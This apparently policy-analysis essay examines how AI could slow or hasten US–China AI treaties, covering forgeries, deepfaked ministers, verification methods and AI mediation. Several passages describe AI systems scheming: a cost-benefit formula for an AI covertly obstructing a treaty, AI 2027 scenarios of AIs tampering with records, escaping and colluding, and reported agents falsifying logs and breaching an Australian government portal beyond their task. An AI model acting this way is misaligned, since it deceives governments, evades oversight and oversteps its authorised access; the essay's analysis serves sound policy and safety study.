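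An AI system could influence a negotiation through the summaries and advice governments already ask AI for, without needing its own media network. It is harder to tell whether interfering would be worth the risk to the system. It would be if *s* × *V* is greater than *d* × *L*, where *V* is what the system would lose under the agreement, *s* is the amount by which interfering would lower the chance of an agreement, *d* is the chance of discovery, and *L* is what the system would lose if people discovered the interference and shut the system down.

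Suppose a system would lose 10 points from an agreement (*V*) and 50 from being discovered (*L*). A campaign that lowered the chance of an agreement by ten percentage points would be worth one point to the system, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below 2 per cent. If the agreement would shut the system down, *V* would also be 50, and the same campaign would be worthwhile at any chance of discovery below 10 per cent. Strict agreements therefore give a system much more reason to interfere than mild ones.

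An agent that will soon stop running has less to lose if it is caught obstructing an agreement. At OpenAI, agents often recruited others that were near the end of their run for the riskiest experiments. But such an agent would have little to gain from delaying a treaty that was years away, unless it cared about what happened to later systems.

A system that wanted to delay an agreement could also do nothing. The United States and China already reject enforceable limits on their AI companies, so the system might get most of the delay it wanted without taking any risk.

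### Playing states against each other

A system that did interfere might try to turn governments against each other. In the trust model described earlier, each state needs to be 67 per cent confident that its rival will restrain its AI programme. If both are 70 per cent confident, a system that advises both could prevent an agreement by reducing either government's confidence below the threshold. If it has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding with each government, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one government refuses is 51 per cent.

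*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario developed with the *AI 2027* team, describes such a strategy. American tests suggest that an AI system called Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 tampers with its records and draws attention to suspicious behaviour by the system testing it, so the results look ambiguous. The president shuts it down anyway and considers a joint pause with China. But China's leading AI system is secretly working with Agent-4, and persuades Chinese experts that the United States shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American ambitions.

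In the story, Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to dozens of governments, warning them that the United States intends to dominate the world. More than a dozen of them refuse American inspections and start using Agent-4. The story is plausible in one respect, because many governments already suspect what Agent-4 tells them.

Governments may see through such an attempt, however. Chinese officials would have reason to question an American model's account of American motives, and they could compare it with reports from their own diplomats. In the scenario, Iran attacks a data centre used by the leading American company, but the United States limits its response because its own AI system warns that Agent-4 and its Chinese ally are causing much of the tension.

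Discovery could also bring rivals together. In the scenario, the United States offers other countries computing power and mutual inspections, and its closest allies quickly join. Before the US–China talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that faster AI development and recent rogue AI incidents made their timing critical. It also saw signs that the two countries might be open to discussing loss of control over AI. Suppose a campaign would lower the chance of an agreement by ten percentage points if it stayed hidden, but raise it by 30 if it were discovered. The campaign would then make an agreement less likely overall only if the chance of discovery were below 25 per cent.

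A system might also prefer a weak agreement to none. Without any agreement, a frightening incident could lead governments to quickly impose strict limits. A declaration without inspections might reassure the public without restricting the system. A system with this preference would try to speed up the talks and weaken the text, so AI could have interfered even if an agreement came quickly.

### When rival AIs work together

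AI systems serving rival states might not expose each other's manipulation. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system recognises what Agent-5 is doing, but the two have more to gain from a deal with each other than from telling their governments. Each then warns its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand over more military power to AI.

In 2029 the two systems propose a treaty under which both countries will end the arms build-up and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve everyone, but it combines the aims of the two misaligned systems and kills most of humanity the following year. In the later scenario, which has a milder ending, the AI systems help to arrange an arms-control treaty within weeks while secretly dividing up the resources of outer space.

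In both stories, the AI systems first increase tension and then support an agreement that suits them. Obstruction would be only one stage of their plan, and governments that judged a treaty by how soon they signed it would miss the greater danger that it serves the AI systems. Even so, Kokotajlo now favours a US–China deal to slow AI development, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise calls for a "verified slowdown". To guard against a treaty like the one in *AI 2027*, the checks would need to be simple enough for people to carry out without relying on the systems being inspected.

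The real incidents are limited evidence of this kind of collusion. At OpenAI, about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same test, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. These agents had similar tasks, and those at OpenAI came from the same company. American and Chinese systems with different aims would first have to agree on what each would get and trust each other not to reveal the plan.

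Trust was already a problem among the OpenAI agents. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages to prove who sent them. Another agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. More capable systems might solve such problems, but they would also have more to gain from betraying one another.

### Evidence that would change the assessment

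The argument that an AI system would deliberately obstruct an agreement is weakest where it assumes that the system has lasting aims and that it would choose to pursue them through quiet delay. The table lists observations that would make each premise more or less likely.

| Premise | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The system has aims beyond its task | Agents keep pursuing an aim after passing their test, or pass it on to models with other tasks | Misconduct disappears when tests have fair solutions and clear limits |
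| An agreement would hinder those aims | Models oppose limits that would not affect their assigned work | Models accept limits, including ones that would shut them down |
| The system understands this | A model's reasoning links a real proposal to its own future without prompting | Models overlook the link even when they have the full text |
| It can influence states | An agent deceives officials for months and changes a decision | Officials regularly catch such attempts early |
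| Delay is cheaper or safer than open resistance | Agents choose slow methods and hide them from human investigators | Agents keep choosing quick, visible methods, or do not interfere |

Researchers could test some of these premises now. They could ask a model to advise a government on two treaties, identical except that one would shut the model down and the other would exempt it. If the model recommended rejecting one treaty in 50 per cent of its answers and the other in 60 per cent, about 390 answers on each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The model's advice on the exempting treaty would serve as the honest baseline that a ministry normally lacks when it looks for bias in an AI adviser. A difference would not prove that the model was protecting itself, because it might have learned from its training data that shutting down AI systems is a bad policy. Finding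 no difference would not rule out self-protection either, because a model that recognised the test might answer more cautiously than in a real negotiation.

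## False evidence, impersonation and incidents that look like attacks

Two governments can both want an agreement on AI and still refuse to sign it if neither can tell whether the other would keep it. Someone could therefore delay the agreement by corrupting the evidence they rely on, without changing what either government wants. AI makes forgeries easier to make, and AI agents now cause real incidents that look like attacks. None of this has visibly delayed talks on AI so far. But when an AI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, even a friendly government took a long time to learn what had happened.

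### Forged proof of a violation

A forger could fabricate a satellite image of an undeclared data centre, a set of leaked training records, or a recording of an engineer describing a secret project. The forger might be a third state that disliked the agreement, or a party that wanted an excuse to leave it.

Forged evidence that a country has broken an agreement predates AI. In October 1924, four days before a British general election, the Daily Mail published a letter that appeared to come from Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International in Moscow. It urged British communists to press for the ratification of two new treaties with the Soviet Union and to spread subversion in the armed forces. Moscow had promised in an earlier trade agreement to refrain from hostile propaganda, so the letter looked like proof that it had broken that promise. Labour, which had signed the treaties,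 lost the election, and the new Conservative government dropped them in November. A Foreign Office historian concluded in 1999 that the letter was almost certainly a forgery. The treaties would probably have failed without it, because the Conservatives already opposed them and Labour would probably have lost anyway.

Forgeries also help governments that break an agreement. Once officials know that anyone can fake a convincing image of a data centre, a government caught with a secret data centre can dismiss genuine photographs of it as AI-generated.

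### Fake ministers

In mid-June 2025 somebody created an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor used an AI-generated copy of his voice to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). On 3 July the State Department warned all its embassies and consulates about the attempts. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) reported that the department thought the impostor probably wanted to manipulate the recipients. There is no public evidence that any of the ministers acted on the messages.

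An earlier impostor held a live video call in September 2024 with Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee. The caller looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had until recently been Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him on politically charged questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. He ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

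Impostors don't always need AI. In June 2022 the mayor of Berlin, Franziska Giffey, ended a video call with a man who appeared to be the mayor of Kyiv after he made odd requests. Journalists later concluded that the impostors had probably reused footage from a real interview.

The pictures convinced Cardin and Giffey, but both noticed that something was wrong with the questions. An impostor with more modest aims might go undetected for longer. In the final hours of a negotiation, a delegate could receive a fake voice message from a minister asking for one more reservation about inspections, a request the real minister might well make. The delegate could check by calling the minister's office, so most such attempts would probably delay a negotiation by hours, or at most days. A fake call that got a delegation to reveal its real bottom line could do more lasting damage.

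### The Medicare breach

Forgery and impersonation require someone who intends to deceive, but the Australian incident began when OpenAI asked an internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

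After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password. It then read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The table combines the article's dates with those in other reports.

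| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
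| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to identify the breach and another four to tell the government. Australian systems had not detected it. Staff did not get to the email sooner partly because they checked the inbox only once a day and it often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

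The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

Working out what had happened was harder. The government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing, three months after the breach, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI's account also changed. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a statement at the end of that month, quoted by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

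The first account may just have been incomplete. Even so, Australia's prime minister called the delay unacceptable and said an inquiry would consider criminal charges, although Australia is an American ally and the company had come forward voluntarily.

### If the portal had been Chinese

Suppose the same agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's server and Chinese security staff had noticed it that morning. They would have seen an American AI system running commands on a government computer and leaving a file behind, which might have looked like preparation for a later attack. If Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation, American officials could truthfully have denied any knowledge, since OpenAI did not identify the breach until August. Once the company admitted the breach, the denial would have looked like a lie, and the story about skin medicines would have looked like a poor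 cover for spying.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. The agent's own records might not be enough to do so. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even accurate logs would come from an American company that Beijing had no reason to trust.

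Real attackers can also use this confusion as an excuse. After the Medicare breach, an intelligence agency caught inside a foreign network could plausibly claim that an AI agent had strayed from its task. A government that always accepted this explanation would encourage more intrusions, but rejecting it every time would mean treating accidents as attacks. A third party could exploit the same doubt by running an American model on rented servers and leaving clues that pointed to an American laboratory.

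### What the incident channel lacks

The US–China channel for AI incidents should help with this problem. When the two governments announced it, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither has published a definition of an incident, a threshold for notifying the other side or the names of the staff who would run the channel.

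Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Analysts who spoke to VOA expect different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many trivial notices, but a high one would leave out the small, puzzling intrusions that a suspicious government might take for spying.

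Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI has its own disclosure framework, but it puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track", under which the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. If a Chinese agency had relied on OpenAI for a warning in June, it would have received nothing through the channel until at least August.

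Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the countries' AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Named staff with known contact details would also offer some protection against impostors. Anyone can set up a Signal account in a minister's name, but a government could refuse to act on an urgent warning until the people at the other end of the channel had confirmed it.

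Even with a working channel, each side would still receive only the other's claims. To prove that an intrusion was accidental, the United States might have to hand over the agent's instructions and records, which could reveal how an American company trains its models. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### How far one alarm should move a government

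How suspicious a government should become after an alarm depends on how often alarms go off for innocent reasons. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is cheating before the alarm, *h* the chance of an alarm if it is cheating, and *f* the chance of an alarm if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the rival is cheating after an alarm as

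*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose 5 per cent of rivals cheat (*p*), and the system raises an alarm for 90 per cent of those that cheat (*h*) and 10 per cent of those that don't (*f*). In 1,000 cases, the 50 cheats set off 45 alarms and the 950 honest rivals set off 95. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, so an alarm should raise the government's estimate of the chance that a rival is cheating from 5 to about 32 per cent. An official who knew only that the system raised false alarms for 10 per cent of honest rivals might wrongly feel 90 per cent sure that the rival was cheating.

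Now suppose forgeries raise *f* to 30 per cent. The honest rivals set off 285 alarms instead of 95, and an alarm should raise suspicion only to about 14 per cent. A government that knows about the forgeries will need two independent alarms to become as suspicious as one made it before. This makes cheating safer, so the agreement is worth less to everyone who intends to keep it.

A government that does not know about the forgeries will overreact instead. In the trust model described earlier, it needs to be 67 per cent confident in its rival. One alarm leaves it just confident enough, at 68 per cent, but a second cuts its confidence to 19 per cent. If alarms are independent, the forgeries raise the chance of two alarms in a row about an honest rival from 1 per cent to 9 per cent.

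An inspection can undo much of this damage. If inspectors are as accurate as the original alarm and their mistakes are independent of the alarm's, a visit that finds nothing lowers suspicion from 32 per cent back to 5 per cent. Without the right to inspect, the government must either remain suspicious or act on its suspicion without this check.

### Chips, sites and computing work

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres or training runs. Governments could use five of them without a suspect's permission: satellite and heat images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three require inspectors to have access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two need chips that can report their location or any unauthorised use. The table covers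 several of these methods, and two that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses for checking what the chips are doing.

| Method | A way to defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake | Governments already use them for other agreements |
| Customs and financial records | Use shell companies, or locally made chips | Governments already use them for other purposes |
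| Inspections of data centres | Smuggle chips to an undeclared site | Usable now, if states grant access |
| Chip location tracking | Extract the chip's secret key | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Tamper with the connections | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Leave the banned work undeclared | Needs a data centre that all sides trust |

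Chip tracking would measure how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers in known places, which limits how far away the chip could be. A signal takes at least about 7 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, so a chip that answered in 5 milliseconds would have to be within 1,000 kilometres. The chip would sign each answer with a secret key. But if someone extracted the key, another device could answer from the declared location while the chip was used elsewhere to train a banned model.

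Spoofing of this kind makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. In the earlier example, with no forgeries, the chance that a rival is cheating falls to 0.6 per cent when no alarm sounds. If spoofing cut *h* from 90 to 45 per cent, that chance would fall only to 3.1 per cent.

Checking how states use their chips is harder than counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone would reveal what a determined state was training. They see more promise in limiting the data that can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run models for users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the site but not to the company's code.

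Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could check whether the chip's memory matches the work declared for it, without revealing secrets. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version might take less than two years to design and test. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but they thought inspections could often substitute for missing technology.

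Inspections are probably the best protection against forged accusations. A forger can invent a shipping record or an anonymous insider, but cannot easily put thousands of chips in a building before inspectors arrive. A state's own satellite images are also hard to fake, unless the forger breaks into its systems. Whistleblower reports are easier to fake, because AI could write convincing leaked documents and pose as an insider for months. Interviewing the supposed insider in person would help.

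China objects to outsiders examining its models and training, so it might refuse inspections. Tracking the location of chips would be less intrusive because it could work without visits and reveal only roughly where a chip is, but existing chips may not be secure enough.

### States have handled forgeries before

A reasonable objection is that governments have dealt with forged documents, double agents and false rumours for centuries. They compare sources and can check a leaked photograph against their own satellite images. Wasil and colleagues note that nations have long used their own intelligence to check compliance with other agreements.

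The record supports the objection up to a point, but experts can expose a forgery too late to affect the decision it supported. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency received documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It exposed them as forgeries within weeks, partly because one letter bore the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. But President George W. Bush had already told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and the invasion began less than two weeks after the agency announced its finding. The forgery may not have changed his decision, since he had other reasons for going to war.

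Analysts could have less evidence to check claims against under an AI agreement than under a missile treaty. They can confirm a missile silo from a photograph, but a data centre training a banned model may look just like one running a model that answers customers' questions. Accidents caused by AI agents are also harder to explain than forged letters, because the country an agent came from may not yet know what it did.

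## What shortens negotiations: shared alarm, AI assistance and treaty rules

AI can also speed up agreements. Alarm over one powerful model apparently helped restart talks between the United States and China in 2026, and AI mediators have helped members of the public find common ground. Some treaty rules also give opponents fewer chances to obstruct an agreement. But alarm has so far produced only modest commitments, and nobody appears to have tested AI mediation between governments. The treaty rules that save the most time often leave out important states to do so.

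### How Mythos affected the talks

The best evidence that alarm sped up diplomacy comes from officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, just before Trump's visit to Beijing. They said alarm in Washington and Beijing over the AI model Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. People in industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Jake Sullivan, who had failed to interest the incoming Trump administration in such talks, said its attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

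This is direct testimony about a cause, and the timing fits. But officials about to attend a summit had reason to present the talks as a response to a shared danger, since that sounds better than a concession. The newspaper quotes no Chinese official on the alarm in Beijing. The two governments also reached their 2024 agreement on nuclear command before Mythos existed, so they can agree on something without such a shock.

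Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers a different explanation in The Straits Times. He thinks Trump has more freedom to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead in AI. Both explanations could be right, because Mythos was frightening and also confirmed the American lead.

The record establishes the order of events, but not whether the summer's incidents with AI agents influenced the talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have started the process. The Medicare breach became public on 24 September, in the week of the Washington summit, too late to have prompted a channel the governments had been exploring since spring. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), US officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met.

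The incidents may still have made the channel seem more urgent or influenced what it would cover. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that unsupervised agents became a prominent concern after OpenAI's systems broke into Australian and American government sites. Drafts of the agreement from before and after July could settle the question if they showed that negotiators added a duty to report such accidents, but neither government has published any.

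Alarm can also make a race more attractive. In the trust model described earlier, a government had to be 67 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. If officials concluded from Mythos that a race was more dangerous than they had thought, and their payoff for a mutual race fell from 4 to 2, they would need only 50 per cent confidence. But if they also concluded that an AI model like Mythos would make a valuable weapon, and their payoff for racing alone rose from 8 to 9, they would again need 67 per cent.

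Trump showed both reactions in his Shenzhen speech. He rejected global regulation but, according to Veja, also said that people needed to be very careful with the negative aspects of AI.

### Whether a crisis could break the deadlock

Chatham House thinks that neither power would currently accept enforceable terms, but that a disaster could change this. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. During a crisis, governments have less time to decide, a few officials gain unusual authority, and opponents find it harder to use a veto. The table shows what followed four earlier crises and how the paper explains the results.

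| Crisis | What followed | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Binding conventions on nuclear safety | The International Atomic Energy Agency gave states a place to negotiate |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | The Financial Stability Board and new rules on bank capital | All major economies suffered at once, and central banks could already act |
| WannaCry ransomware attack, 2017 | Stronger national cyber authorities, but little international regulation | No international body had jurisdiction |
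| COVID-19 pandemic | Little lasting international machinery | States argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines |

The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted the convention, requiring them to notify one another quickly of accidents that could affect other countries. It came into force the following month. Negotiators moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on reporting such accidents. The convention did not limit how many reactors a country could build, and the US–China channel similarly would not limit what AI companies can train.

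Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers equally, it occurs in a field with trusted experts, and institutions already exist to respond. The agent incidents of 2026 only partly met these conditions. Cybersecurity has respected experts, but the known victims were mostly American or Australian, and investigators took weeks or months to work out what had happened. China could reasonably have concluded that American companies had a problem and should fix it.

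Widespread damage is not enough to speed up international agreement. The WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million, yet it led mainly to national reforms. Governments spent much of the COVID-19 pandemic blaming one another, although it killed more than seven million people by official counts and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million.

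After a disaster, a campaign against an AI agreement could therefore encourage each country to blame the other until public attention moved on. In the simple war of attrition described earlier, where each side loses 1 point for each month of delay and getting its preferred deal is worth an extra 24 points, the two sides have a 39 per cent chance of settling within six months. If a crisis raised the monthly loss to 4 points for those six months, the chance would rise to 86 per cent. If an argument over blame kept the loss at 1 point for the first three months, before it rose to 4, the chance would be 71 per cent.

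Rules made in a hurry can also be unfair. After the financial crisis, richer economies dominated the bodies that wrote the new rules, and poorer countries hurt by the crash had little influence. An AI disaster could have a similar result if the United States and China drafted a response in a week and presented it to everyone else.

Another weakness of the historical argument is that Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main cases, the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, because governments responded to them in different ways. The cases can suggest why some responses worked, but they cannot show how often a crisis leads to an agreement. Governments also survived all three. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare now so that they can act if a crisis comes. Waiting for a disaster would be a poor plan if the first serious one involved a model that nobody could withdraw.

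### AI as a mediator

An AI mediator works for all sides at once, unlike the AI advisers discussed earlier. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in an election. The group votes on the best drafts and criticises the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to write new versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

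The original experiments, published in 2024, involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The AI's advantage was modest, but it needed only seconds for work that took human mediators several minutes. Revised statements won more approval than the first versions. Most of the system's success came from the simulated election, so a government that asked a chatbot for a compromise without this step might get worse results.

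Other researchers are testing AI for use before the two sides meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compares an AI system with a human mediator in two studies of a conflict between roommates. The AI can interview everyone privately at the same time and write a report for whoever leads the talks.

No published trial appears to have used an AI mediator between governments, but the 1978 Camp David negotiations suggest that one could help. American mediators there wrote a draft peace agreement, collected Egyptian and Israeli criticisms and revised the text, going through 23 drafts in 13 days. The Habermas Machine follows much the same procedure and could produce 23 drafts in minutes, but the delegations would still have to read them and consult their governments. Drafting software also could not offer both countries American support, as President Carter could.

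Neutral analysis has helped too. During negotiations on the law of the sea in the 1970s, India proposed that companies pay $60 million upfront for each seabed mining site, while the United States wanted no initial fee. Both governments changed their positions after a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the Indian fee would make mining almost impossible but that companies could afford a smaller one. The United States still refused to join the convention, largely because it objected to the seabed mining rules.

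Participants in these experiments had little reason to lie about their views, since they gave up nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting age. The method may be harder to apply to governments, which have good reason to exaggerate their objections to a cap on computing power because they might have to shut down a project if they endorsed it.

Suppose a mediator must choose between two drafts for 20 states. Nineteen states rate the first draft 9 out of 10 and one rates it 2, while all 20 rate the second draft 6. The first has the higher average, 8.65, but under consensus rules the unhappy state could block it. A mediator that always protected the least satisfied state would choose the second draft. Any state that preferred the second draft could then get it by pretending to hate the first.

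Tessler and colleagues recognise this danger. Their system uses rankings partly because participants could exploit ratings by overstating their dislike. But rankings don't remove a state's power to block. The system also tended to give minority views too much weight after processing criticisms. In diplomacy, that might reward the delegation that complained most.

AI mediation therefore seems most promising where governments already want a deal and are struggling with the wording. In the autonomous-weapons talks, it could have suggested alternatives to "negotiate", but Russia objected to the commitment itself. The United States and China would also have to agree on whose model to use, or each run their own and compare the drafts. Using two models would be slower but would reduce the risk of a biased mediator.

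### Rules that leave less to obstruct

Negotiators can also change the procedure so that a reluctant state has fewer chances to hold up the others. Majority voting prevents a single state from blocking an agreement, as it can under consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to three.

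The vote could not make any country join the treaty. China, India and Russia abstained, and only China has since joined. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Trump announced in 2019 that the country would not become a party. A majority vote could similarly produce an AI treaty that the two leading AI powers ignored. Majority voting would be more useful for a text on definitions or reporting, where a shared standard might influence companies even in countries that voted against it.

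Ratification can also delay a treaty by years. Negotiators can shorten the delay by letting the treaty take effect once enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by only 11 states, provided they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after states adopted it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

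The drawback is that early members accept limits while others remain free to develop AI without them. Basing the threshold on members' share of the technology would help, but it gives large countries a veto. If the United States had 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an invented figure), all other states together could not meet a threshold above 30 per cent. A lower threshold would let the treaty take effect without the United States, the country whose membership would matter most.

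Small groups can avoid the difficulty of bargaining with everyone at once. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had discussed a nuclear test ban for years when their negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963. They finished a treaty in under two weeks, partly by leaving out underground tests, which had caused the main dispute over inspections. More than 100 other countries then signed it. France and China refused and later tested weapons in the atmosphere, China as late as 1980.

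A first AI agreement between the United States and China would cover the most important companies, but it would also confirm the fear that two countries will write the rules for everyone. States that join later usually have to accept terms they did not negotiate, though the founders could offer a scheduled review in which every member has a vote.

Drafting a text before governments are ready to sign it saves time once they are. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons and had a full draft years before the political conditions were right. They recommend preparing similar texts for AI, with a fixed core and interchangeable parts for different kinds of crisis, and want states to use existing enforcement bodies where possible.

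Countries had proposed something like the Kigali amendment as early as 2009, so preparation did not make those negotiations short. It saved drafting time, but governments still needed time to accept the idea. The states and institutes with the resources to draft treaties in advance would also gain influence over the result. A public draft also gives opponents years to find its most unpopular clause, as opponents of the pandemic agreement did with its supposed powers over lockdowns. A secret draft would avoid this but look less legitimate when it was released.

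### Technical cooperation and reliable channels

Rivals can sometimes make progress on a disputed treaty by working together on a narrow technical problem. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they did not bring it into force until 1990, partly because of doubts about whether they could measure each other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, and the two governments then agreed on new verification rules.

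Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which AI research could play a similar role. They consider the risks that cooperation might make AI systems more capable as well as safer, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a participant hide a weakness in shared software. They find that these risks are relatively low for research on verification and on shared protocols.

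Testing models for dangerous abilities can be more sensitive, because checking whether a model could help with a biological or nuclear weapon may require researchers to discuss information that governments keep secret. This could complicate American plans. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. They could share general methods without sharing the questions about weapons.

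Governments have shared sensitive safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons, and an accidental launch by either country would have endangered both. An AI company might similarly share a method for stopping agents from copying themselves, if the method revealed nothing about how to train a better model.

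Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries. The two governments can draw on these researchers, but a bilateral research project leaves other states dependent on its results. It can also give the impression of progress while the two sides avoid discussing limits.

Reliable channels address delays caused by false messages and misunderstandings. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The two countries agreed to set up a direct, encrypted link the following June. A modern channel could add digital signatures. The sender would sign each message with a secret key and the recipient would check it with a matching public key, so an impostor who copied a minister's voice could not forge the minister's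 signature. The signature would prove who sent a message, but not that its contents were true.

A secure line also helps only if both governments answer it. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. Frequent routine contact might make both governments less willing to suspend the channel, since they would lose something they used. A two-country line would still not help other countries affected by incidents, such as Australia.

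### AI agents that obey treaties

A more ambitious proposal would build compliance into AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that would follow a government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify any rules that might apply, interpret them and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance exceeded a level set in the treaty.

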